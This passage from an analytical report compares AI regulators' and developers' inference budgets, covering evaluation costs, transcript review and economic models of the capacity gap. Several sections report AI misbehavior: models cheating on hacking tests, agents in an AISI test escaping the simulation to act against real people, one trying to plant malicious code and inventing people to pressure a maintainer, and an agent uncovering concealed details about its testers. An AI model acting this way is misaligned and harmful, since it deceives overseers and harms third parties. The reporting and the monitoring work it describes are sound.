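The curves so far compare one token budget with another, but a regulator also has to decide when to pay a person instead of buying more tokens. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

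METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each over five days to cover both experiments and tokens.

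Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no progress, and their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best result, from Opus 4.8, was a speedup of about 1.5 percent, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 percent of that speedup. He described the agents' work as mostly fiddling with knobs.

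These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1 percent improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments taking 70 to 90 percent of the money in most runs. The shape of the curves is more reliable. Agents made their progress early and then slowed, which METR attributes to their finding only certain kinds of improvement and soon running out. A second run would mostly find the same ones.

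For research of this kind, a developer that spent $1 million on agents would get far less than a hundred times what an agency got for $10,000. Past the first few thousand dollars, both would do better to pay people. This favors an agency that has kept its experts, but the advantage may not last. The GPT-6 models came out after METR's test, and METR points out that there is no longer an expenditure horizon once agents beat people at every budget.

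### What a small budget misses

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete a ten-hour hacking task 80 percent of the time. An agency that allows 2.5 million tokens per task measures a time horizon of 2 hours and reports the model is well below the threshold. The developer allows 50 million tokens, measures 14 hours and knows the model is above it. Both ran their tests correctly, but a well-funded attacker could use a capability that the public believes the model lacks.

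A limited compute budget can make an evaluator underestimate what an agent can do, but not overestimate it. If the agent breaks into the network, an evaluator with more compute has no reason to doubt the result. If it fails, the agency has learned only that it fails within that budget. An agency with less compute therefore has weaker evidence when it reports that an agent lacks a capability. It can at least state the budget and whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. Most evaluators don't report even that much. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token budget.

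Testers keep budgets small partly to save money. A run at AISI's cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which adds up over many tasks. Many testers also set low caps out of habit, because older models gained little from higher ones. In a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that the frameworks developers use to judge whether a model is dangerous should allow for realistic use with a lot of compute.

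An agency that can't measure the whole curve might try to predict performance at high token limits from runs at low ones, and AISI is working on ways to do this. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next, while the full evaluation took 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they also found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model can solve. Shorter runs can therefore show that a model is better than its predecessor, but not whether it has reached a particular threshold, which is usually what the regulator wants to know.

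### Which kind of work regulators do

Most of the steep curves come from hacking, mathematics and code, where an agent can test its own work, but much of what a regulator does is reading. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), the closest published comparison, tested the same models on offensive security work, which involved breaking into practice systems, and on defensive work, which involved searching a company's logs after an attack and answering questions about what happened.

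On the offensive tasks, raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76 to 86 percent. On the log investigations, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The strongest models nearly reached their best scores within about twenty searches. Choosing the right searches mattered more than running many. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score with 603 tool calls in total, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored ten points lower with 1,867.

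This is only one set of 31 questions, and the logs have been public since 2017, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The agents also got a hint after each wrong answer, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Still, the task resembles a regulator's review of a developer's logs more than any hacking test does.

Compute still matters for log review even when the curve for a single question is flat, because there are so many logs. Reading twice as many takes twice the tokens and finds about twice as many incidents, a much better return than a logarithmic curve gives. As in the opening example, a hundredfold gap matters most for rare events. An agency that reads a random 1 percent of the logs has a 63 percent chance of catching misbehavior that happened a hundred times, but only a 1 percent chance if it happened once. The agency may need to read far more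 logs than it can pay for, though it doesn't need to analyze each one more deeply than the developer does.

Reading is also easy to divide among agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* finds that a team of agents under a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts. On problems where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. An agency could give a thousand agents one incident report each, but it would do better to use a single agent to reconstruct how one incident unfolded.

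Judging whether a developer's safety argument holds up is probably more like HealthBench. The agent gets no feedback on whether its verdict was right, sometimes for years, and deliberating longer may only lead it to abandon a good answer. A hundred times as many tokens would help the developer little on such a question, so a small agency with good people can keep up.

Most regulatory tasks probably involve reading and judging documents, where the amount of compute per task matters little. Tests for dangerous capabilities are fewer, but a mistake there could do the most harm, and extra tokens keep improving the results of most of them. An agency with limited compute would do well to use modest amounts on each document and very large amounts on testing for the few capabilities it most needs to rule out.

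## What an agency gains in absolute terms

Even a modest inference budget lets an agency do work it could not do a few years ago. Some jobs, such as testing one new model, reading one safety report or checking one incident file, have a fixed size and get cheaper as inference does. Other jobs, such as testing every new model or following up every incident, grow with the industry. Their total cost falls only if the cost per case drops faster than the number of cases rises.

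Reviewing a safety report, for example, is a fixed job. A 200-page report has perhaps 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens. At the summer list price for GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading costs 27 cents. If an agency asks fifty questions and the model rereads the whole report for each, the total is about $14, including the answers. Any agency can afford that, but it still needs someone who knows what to ask.

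### The cost of testing one model

Testing costs more than reading. In AISI's 50-million-token hacking tests, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 turns instead, and its average cost ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. The expense comes from running many tasks and repeating each one. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI made 475 runs per model when it tested five frontier models' hacking abilities in July. At $10 a run, that would be $4,750 per model, probably less than a month's salary for one of the engineers involved.

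Longer runs cost considerably more. The figures below are for 475 runs on Terra at three token limits. They assume that every run uses its full limit and that the agent reads nine tokens for each one it writes, which makes the average price $3 per million tokens. AISI used the lowest limit in earlier tests and the middle one as its cap in the hacking tests. The highest reflects its observation that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

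| Token limit per run | Cost per run | Cost of 475 runs | Cost of 475 runs if prices fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $7.50 | $3,600 | $360 |
| 50 million | $150 | $71,000 | $7,100 |
| 500 million | $1,500 | $713,000 | $71,000 |

The figure in the middle row is fifteen times what AISI's average of $10 implies. Many runs end early because the agent succeeds, and developers usually charge much less for text that a model has just read, which is most of what an agent reads. The table's figures are therefore close to the maximum for Terra, although a more expensive model could exceed them. Even the largest test would take less than 1 percent of AISI's yearly budget, so AISI could afford one for every major release. Fourteen such tests would use up the maximum that CAISI can receive in a year.

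If the price per token falls tenfold, an agency can raise its token limit tenfold without spending more per run. AISI raised its limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, so a run would have cost twice as much even at a tenth of the price.

Falling prices also help an agency less with testing models than with reading safety reports. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, so an agency reading a safety report can switch to any cheaper model that is good enough. But to test a new model, the agency has to run that model at the developer's price, which may be no lower than the previous model's.

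Irregular has proposed choosing the token limit that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because nearly every attempt fails, and when it is very high, because agents that have already gone wrong keep using tokens. The lowest cost lies somewhere in between, and it gives a fair idea of what an attack would cost a criminal who planned it well. But the success rate can keep rising beyond that point, so an agency that wants to rule out a capability may have to set a higher limit and accept the waste.

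Testing a model takes a fixed amount of work only while the test still works. Once new models beat the test every time, as the GPT-6 models did with Zero Energy, the agency has to build a harder one, and the price of a run doesn't include the cost of building it.

### Stopping a test early

Evaluators usually set the number of runs before they begin. If they plan fifty runs of every task, they waste most of them on tasks the model always or never solves, and may still have too few for the tasks in between. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that determines during the test whether more runs are worthwhile.

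After each new result, optstop updates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true performance. It ends the test when the interval is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. If neither happens, the test uses all its planned runs. These rules apply both to repeated runs of one task and to groups of tasks. For a group, optstop uses a statistical model that pools the results while allowing for some tasks being harder than others, because otherwise the tasks that stopped early would distort the average.

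Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. If a fault shows up once in 5,000 runs, 200 clean runs will make the estimate look settled at zero. To prevent this, optstop requires more data whenever the estimated success rate falls below 1 percent. This is reasonable, but the savings will probably be smallest in searches for rare faults, where an agency most needs them.

AISI tried optstop with three kinds of scoring, each at low, medium and high levels of model performance. Optstop cut the number of planned runs by between 57 and 97 percent without affecting the estimated scores. With savings in that range, an agency could do 2.3 to 33 times as many tests for the same money.

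Those savings come from public benchmarks of mathematics problems and science questions, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond. Runs on them are short, so an evaluator can plan many repeats and then cancel most of them. AISI acknowledges that a test with fewer planned runs would save a smaller share. An evaluator who planned only five runs of a 500-million-token task would have few to cancel, although each cancelled run would save up to $1,500 at Terra's prices. A cautious agency can first use optstop in a "shadow" mode, which reports what stopping early would have saved while the full test continues.

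### Reading the transcripts

A score alone can mislead. In the July tests, all five models tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so somebody had to check the transcripts to see how they got their results. A transcript records an agent's messages, its commands and the responses. Five models with 475 runs each produce 2,375 transcripts.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If each were thirty pages, someone reading 200 pages every working day would need almost four years to read them all. The study found agents refusing tasks or failing to use their tools properly, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is. When CAISI searched its own evaluations for cheating, it decided that people couldn't feasibly read every transcript and had AI models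 review them.

Single transcripts have also become very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI research ability that generated almost 13 million tokens. If all of those tokens were text, a person would need about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read them. Terra could read them once for $26.

Their tool, also called Transect, uses a model to divide the agents' work into phases and label what they were doing. It then puts the labels on a timeline with the tokens used and the work agents passed to one another. In this case, the agents spent most of their effort running things and writing up a paper, with little sign of a sustained attempt to come up with hypotheses. An agency couldn't have learned this from a score, and it helps in judging how close agents are to doing research by themselves.

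People still have to check the labels. AISI's *Transect* (2026), a post introducing the tool, explains that a model's judgments about a transcript can be wrong or misleading, so reviewers need to see the passages behind them and how the model reached them. Reviewers can also get different answers by changing the model or the list of behaviors it looks for. Transect therefore stores the list in a file that another reviewer can reuse, and links each label to the part of the transcript it describes. An expert can then spend an afternoon on the passages that matter, but may never see a passage that the model mislabeled as routine.

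### Looking for faults in code

AISI has also used frontier models to attack its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of the platform with no real data. Staff assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work. They tried three methods: having a model read the source code, letting an agent probe the system by itself, and having a security researcher direct a model and approve each of its actions.

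The second and third methods both uncovered a five-step way for an ordinary user to access other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000.

Staff time cost far more than that. If five people worked on the exercise full time at £400 a day, which is a guess, they cost £20,000. Reading the source code used the most staff time of any method, although it had looked the cheapest because it took almost no effort to start. The models gave "high" or "critical" labels to many problems that were less serious, impossible to exploit, or deliberate choices by the platform's builders, and only the most experienced engineers could tell these from the serious ones.

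The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger exercise that ran into the same difficulty. For a month, nine public organizations used frontier models to scan their published code. They spent £13,000 on tokens and got 407 findings, or about £32 each. The findings included critical weaknesses, and the organizations have since fixed all of these. One team passed each batch of code through six agents in turn, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line of the result.

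The case study concludes that "agents generate candidate findings far faster than humans can validate them." If an engineer needed half a day to check each finding, checking all 407 would take ten engineers the whole month.

The human-limited share, the part of a job that people must still do, limits how much an agency can gain. If checking used to take a fifth of the staff's time and agents take over everything else, the same staff can handle at most five times as many cases, however cheap tokens become. The gain would be smaller if the agents produced more false alarms than people did.

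In both exercises, the people checking the findings knew the systems or worked beside people who did. An agency inspecting a developer's code wouldn't have that advantage. It could buy the same scan for a similar price, but it would have to ask the developer's engineers which findings were real.

### Slow adoption in government

These examples come from organizations that were keen to try the technology, and most of government moves more slowly. Vaintrob gives several reasons besides the shortage of technical staff. Officials take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it works. Government data is often sensitive and badly organized, and some of it is still on paper. She adds that a fixed delay does more harm as progress speeds up, because the models used by an agency that is always a year behind will fall further short of the best ones.

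She also worries that agencies will wait too long and then hurry. After a crisis, they might use AI for important work without testing it properly, when they have little in-house expertise and only a few powerful suppliers to choose from. For an agency that examines AI developers, those suppliers could be the companies it examines.

Adoption has sped up since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI that US federal agencies reported for 2025, up 69 percent from 2024 and five times the number in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. Large agencies reported 76 percent of the total, an average of 211 each, while agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported an average of five. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60 percent were pilots or hadn't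 started operating.

The count doesn't measure how much work AI does, because a chatbot that a few people use and a system that processes every benefit claim each count as one. So the figures support Vaintrob's view that adoption is uneven better than her view that government is falling further behind. Supporting the second view would require comparable figures for companies.

Budget timing is another obstacle. Brookings notes that US agencies start planning their budgets about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. If the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, it will fall 11- to 32-fold in that time. An agency could easily request ten times what it needs for reading documents, or far too little for testing models that nobody had announced when it planned its budget.

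AISI is an exception to much of this because it works with frontier models every day and builds its own tools. The federal figures are a better guide to what would happen if an ordinary department took on the same work.

### When the agency's own agents misbehave

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, agents had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organizations.

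AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents caused real harm.

AISI's test setup contributed to the problem. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents open internet access, both common practice in tests of how dangerous a model can be. It had also made mistakes in some instructions, which led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

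Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then spent days reviewing the full set with automated scanning and expert reading. The misbehavior had started on July 25 and went unnoticed for three days because AISI had general security monitoring but nothing that monitored the test itself.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring of evaluations, and changed how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Some testing continued in the meantime, and in late September AISI published results from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks on software more often than earlier OpenAI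 models had.

The 122 runs would have cost about $1,200 at $10 each. They led to a two-month pause in the most important tests while, by AISI's estimate, models' hacking abilities were doubling every few months. A larger inference budget would not have shortened the pause, because its length depended on how quickly staff could make the tests safe.

Live monitoring should be cheap by comparison if a model does it. An agent rereads its own record many times, but a monitor could read each new entry once. If a 50-million-token run contained a million tokens of new text, Terra could read that text for $2. Staff time is again the larger expense, because somebody has to respond to each alarm. If one run in fifty set off a false alarm, a test of 475 runs would interrupt staff nine or ten times.

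Keeping tests safe also takes more work as models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider this soon enough. In April, it had already described an experiment in which an agent inside a closed test environment worked out that it was at AISI, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial efforts to hide this information.

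## Whether the relative gap widens or narrows

Cheaper inference helps developers as well as regulators, so an agency can do far more than it used to and still fall further behind the companies it examines. Whether that happens depends mostly on how much each side spends per employee and how much of the work people still have to do.

### Staff plus AI labor

Suppose an organization's capacity, Y, is the work its staff can do, L, plus the AI labor it buys, M. All three are in person-days of work per day:

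Y = L + M

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add people and AI together in the same way when they consider a future system that can fully replace a human researcher.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff who each use $2,400 of inference a day, the October median at OpenAI, and an agency has 100 staff who each use $50. If $100 of inference does one person-day of work, the developer's $2.4 million a day adds 24,000 person-days of AI labor to its staff's 1,000, for a total of 25,000. The agency's $5,000 a day adds 50 to its staff's 100, for a total of 150. Automation raises the agency's capacity by 50%, but the developer goes from having 10 times the agency's capacity to having about 167 times.

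If the price of AI labor then falls tenfold, to $10 per person-day, the developer's capacity rises to 241,000 and the agency's to 600. The agency's capacity has quadrupled, but the ratio of the developer's capacity to the agency's has grown to 402.

The reason is that cheap AI labor makes staff count for less. Without AI, the ratio is simply that of staff, 10 to 1. If AI labor were almost free, staff would hardly matter and the ratio would approach that of the inference budgets, which is 480 to 1. Each fall in price moves the ratio from the first number toward the second. With b for daily inference spending per employee, p for the price of a person-day of AI labor, and D and A for developer and agency:

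Y_D / Y_A = (L_D / L_A) × (1 + b_D / p) / (1 + b_A / p)

If both sides spend the same amount per employee, the ratio stays at 10 whatever the price. Automation narrows the gap if the agency spends more per employee than the developer, and widens it if the agency spends less, regardless of which side is larger. The $50 in the example is deliberately low. With a tenth of its budget, AISI could spend $356 on each of its technical staff, and the ratio would then be 55 instead of 167.

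### The part that people still have to do

In the model so far, AI labor can replace people completely. Suppose instead that only people can do a share s of the work, such as deciding what to test or judging whether a result is real. A staff of L can then complete at most L/s units of work, so capacity is the smaller of L + M and L/s.

If s is 0.2, the developer can't do more than 5,000 person-days of work a day, and the agency can't do more than 500. The table shows the example with these limits.

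| | Developer | Agency | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 900 |
| s = 0, AI labor at $100 | 25,000 | 150 | 167 | 24,850 |
| s = 0, AI labor at $10 | 241,000 | 600 | 402 | 240,400 |
| s = 0.2, AI labor at $100 | 5,000 | 150 | 33 | 4,850 |
| s = 0.2, AI labor at $10 | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,500 |

With a human-limited share of 0.2, the ratio rises and then falls as AI labor gets cheaper. The developer spends so much that it reaches its cap while AI labor still costs $600 per person-day. At that price the agency has gained almost nothing, and the ratio peaks at 46. Further price cuts help only the agency, which reaches its own cap at $12.50. From then on the ratio is 10, the same as when neither had AI.

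At $100 per person-day, the developer needs only $400,000 a day to reach its cap, so the other $2 million a day buys nothing useful. The agency could reach its cap with $40,000 a day, or $10 million over a working year. That is eight times what it spends in the example, but only a sixtieth of what the developer spends. An agency in this position can get back to the old ratio without matching the developer's budget, by buying enough AI labor to keep its own people fully occupied with the work only they can do.

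That conclusion depends on s staying constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology on research. The technology lets each unit of compute do more research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

The paper treats research tasks as complements, meaning that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Under this assumption, an agency can gain ground as models get cheaper and lose it again as they become more capable. Cheaper AI labor cut the developer-to-agency ratio from 33 to 10. But if better models also cut s from 0.2 to 0.02, the developer's cap rises to 50,000 person-days, while the agency can afford only 600 even at $10 each, and the ratio rises to 83.

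### Ratio and difference

When s is 0.2, the ratio ends where it began, but the difference is five times larger than before automation. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, so that the gap narrows by one and widens by the other. Suppose that s is 0 and AI labor costs $100, as in the earlier case, but the agency's inference budget grows tenfold while the developer's doubles. The agency's capacity rises from 150 to 600 and the developer's from 25,000 to 49,000. The ratio falls by about half, from 167 to 82, while the difference nearly doubles, from 24,850 to 48,400.

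The director is right when returns are logarithmic, as AISI and others have measured on many hacking tasks, because the difference in performance then depends only on the ratio of capacities. Suppose every tenfold increase in capacity adds 10 points to performance on some test, starting from zero points at one person-day. The agency's increase takes it from 21.8 points to 27.8, and the developer's takes it from 44.0 to 46.9. The difference in performance shrinks from 22 points to 19, although the difference in capacity doubles.

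The critic is right about work with proportional returns, such as reading logs, where twice the capacity covers twice the material. In such work, a rich organization finds as much with an extra 1,000 person-days as a poor one does, at least until it has read all the logs.

### When the two sides compete

Economists use contest success functions to describe how rivals' efforts affect their chances of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*, about groups that spend money to win favors from government. The agency's chance of winning would be:

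P_A = Y_A^m / (Y_A^m + Y_D^m)

The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effort matters. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so doubling both doesn't change the result.

A race to find a hidden fault fits it well. If every person-day has the same small chance of finding the fault, m is 1, and the agency's chance of finding the fault first equals its share of all the searching. Before automation, that share is 100 out of 1,100, or 9 percent. With s at 0 and AI labor at $100, it is 150 out of 25,150, or 0.6 percent. Who finds the fault first matters to the public only if the developer would keep quiet about it rather than report and fix it.

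Jack Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in 1989, in which the difference in effort decides the contest:

P_A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Y_D − Y_A)))

In a hypothetical court dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release, the developer files arguments, the agency rebuts as many as it can, and the unanswered ones sway the court. If the developer files 20 arguments and the agency rebuts 10, 10 go unanswered. If they file 2,000 and rebut 1,000, the ratio is the same but 1,000 go unanswered. The constant k sets how much each unanswered argument counts. The table uses an arbitrary k of 0.001 per person-day and a human-limited share of 0.2.

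| | Agency's chance if the ratio decides | Agency's chance if the difference decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 9% | 29% |
| AI labor at $100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| AI labor at $10 | 9% | 1% |

Once AI labor is cheap enough, the agency recovers completely if the outcome depends on the ratio between the two sides' capacity, but hardly recovers if it depends on the difference, because the developer's lead grows as both sides' capacity grows.

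Hirshleifer thought the ratio model suited open battlefields where both armies are fully informed, and the difference model suited wars where the weaker side can hide and information is incomplete. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose under the ratio model but keeps some chance under the difference model. Legal rules can give an agency a similar refuge. If the law forbids release until the developer has proved its case, the agency can win without answering every argument.

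Hirshleifer's formula becomes Tullock's if performance decides the contest and rises with the logarithm of capacity. So the ratio of the two sides' capacities is the better guide to a contest over finding rare capabilities, where returns are roughly logarithmic. When the contest is over volume, it is better to use the difference.

Either formula should count only the effort each side puts into the contest. Most of a developer's staff and agents are building products. If the developer with 5,000 person-days puts 5 percent of them into a race against an agency that commits all of its 150, the agency's chance of winning is 150 out of 400, or 38 percent. A small agency can therefore do well by putting all its effort into a few contests, unless the developer responds in kind, as it probably would if a product launch were at stake.

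### When there is such a thing as enough

Success in much of an agency's work depends on its own capacity, not on the developer's. Suppose a thorough examination of a new model takes 10,000 person-days and the agency has 30 days before the release. If the agency can do 100 person-days of work a day, it completes less than a third of the examination in time. If it can do 600, it finishes in 17 days. In the example, the agency therefore fails when the developer has 10 times its capacity and succeeds when the developer has 402 times its capacity.

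The developer's added capacity can still affect how long the agency takes if an adequate examination comes to require more work. Suppose s is 0.2, the price is $10, and the developer uses its fivefold increase in capacity to build a product that takes five times as much work to examine. The examination now takes 50,000 person-days, and an agency that can do 500 a day needs 100 days, as long as it needed before automation. Whether standards will rise this far is outside the model. Having more agents might multiply the work of examining everything that a developer's own agents do inside the company by five, but it probably won't do the same for testing whether a model can help someone make a known pathogen.

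When an agency has to meet a fixed standard, it can estimate what the work will cost and request that amount. It can't budget this way when it is competing with a developer, because the amount it needs depends on how much the developer spends. This is a good reason for lawmakers to write duties with a definite endpoint where they can, for example by requiring specified tests at specified token budgets instead of asking an agency to find whatever the developer may have missed.

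### How much still needs people

The example gives opposite results depending on whether s is 0 or 0.2, so the real value of s matters. The best public evidence comes from OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and on 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

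If people had to redo every failed task in full and could ignore the successful ones, s would be 0.21 for monitoring training runs and 0.75 for writing serving code. No matter how cheap tokens became, a team could monitor almost five times as many runs as before but write only a third more code.

The human-limited share also seems to be falling quickly. The agents' success rate without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. By the same arithmetic, s fell from 0.77 to 0.54, and the most a team could produce rose from 1.3 to 1.9 times its unaided output. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent.

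This estimate of s could be too high or too low. A failed task may need only a small correction, which would lower s. But people also have to check the tasks that succeed, and researchers presumably keep some work away from agents, both of which would raise it. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. Still, with failure rates between 21 and 75 percent, s is unlikely to be near 0.

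OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck. The same follows from the model, in which staff at the cap spend the whole day on the part that only they can do. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by phase of research and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of them in August. Automation has gone much further in troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Udinmwen reports that in November the company said "humans are still central to AI development".

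Scientists outside AI companies also stay involved. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for more expertise. A follow-up might take ten seconds or an afternoon, so this rate doesn't measure s. But these scientists mostly used AI for reading and writing, which is closer to an agency's daily work than serving code is.

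Surveys suggest that AI increases productivity much less than in the example, where it multiplies the developer's capacity by 25 when s is 0. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If a developer's capacity doubled and the agency's stayed the same, the ratio would rise from 10 to 20.

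Research results are another check, and they don't depend on workers' opinions of their own productivity. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Doubling is a large change for a company that was already moving fast, but it is again far below 25-fold.

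The share of work that can't be automated could be higher or lower for an agency than for a developer. Watching a training run for problems is much like reviewing an agent's logs, so the 79 percent figure is encouraging for regulators. But an official has to take responsibility for a decision to fine a company or clear a model, and has to understand the case well enough to defend it. If both sides have reached their caps, the developer's lead is the ratio of its staff to the agency's, multiplied by s_A/s_D. With ten times the agency's staff, a developer ends up 20 times ahead if the agency's share is 0.4 and its own is 0.2, or 5 times ahead if the shares are reversed.

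### Whether chips can replace researchers

AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or AI systems to think of them. If a developer has 25 times as much labor but no more chips for experiments, its research may speed up by less than a factor of 25.

Economists answer this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and better-designed experiments can make up for having fewer of them. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and researchers with no chips to run their experiments on add little. Whitfill and Wu write research effort F as a function of research compute K and labor L, with a weight γ:

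F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is based on the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that increase relative to the change in prices implies a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute and labor are good substitutes.

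But experiments also grew larger, because researchers often have to test an idea on a near-frontier model. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

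The size of the gap depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. In the table below, compute and labor have equal weight. The agency starts with a tenth of the developer's research compute and a tenth of its staff, and neither side gets more research compute. Labor grows as in the example with s at 0 and AI labor at $100, rising 25-fold for the developer and by 50% for the agency.

| σ | Developer's research output, as a multiple | Agency's research output, as a multiple | Ratio between them |
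|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 10 | 1.24 | 80 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.22 | 41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

We can't tell from the data which row is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption weakens the estimate near zero the most, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the findings as inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams randomized amounts of labor and compute or, as a cheaper option, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

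In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team to keep coding agents, but only 30 percent of its compute, according to EconoTimes. Researchers seem to value a given percentage of their compute more than the same percentage of their colleagues. If σ is 1, these answers imply that compute has about 59 percent of the weight in research and labor 41 percent, and that the agents raise a team's output by about 23 percent. Nobody asked the researchers about changing both inputs together, so their answers can't show whether σ is 1.

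In a July note, METR (2026) similarly guesses that overall research and development will go twice as fast only when each researcher is about 3.5 times as productive, because the work also depends on compute. Developers' research therefore probably speeds up by less than their AI labor grows, and the shortfall is larger the further σ falls below 1.

If compute and labor are complements, a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back a developer's research more than an agency's testing, because the agency mostly examines finished models and needs fewer training experiments. But a developer with more AI labor than its experiments can use might use the surplus for other work, such as preparing evidence for a dispute with the agency. The gap could then narrow in research and widen in litigation.

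Developers' research could also speed itself up, since better models do better research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating, without more staff or chips, if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain is 9 percent and rising. Forethought, a research organization, has argued that this feedback is likely strong enough to sustain acceleration once AI can fully automate the research, though it names limited computing power as a main obstacle. An agency outside this feedback loop would get the resulting models later than the developer and pay more to run them.

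### What would widen or narrow the gap

The table below applies the model under different conditions, each starting from the same 1,000 staff against 100. "At their caps" means each side has as much AI labor as its people can use.

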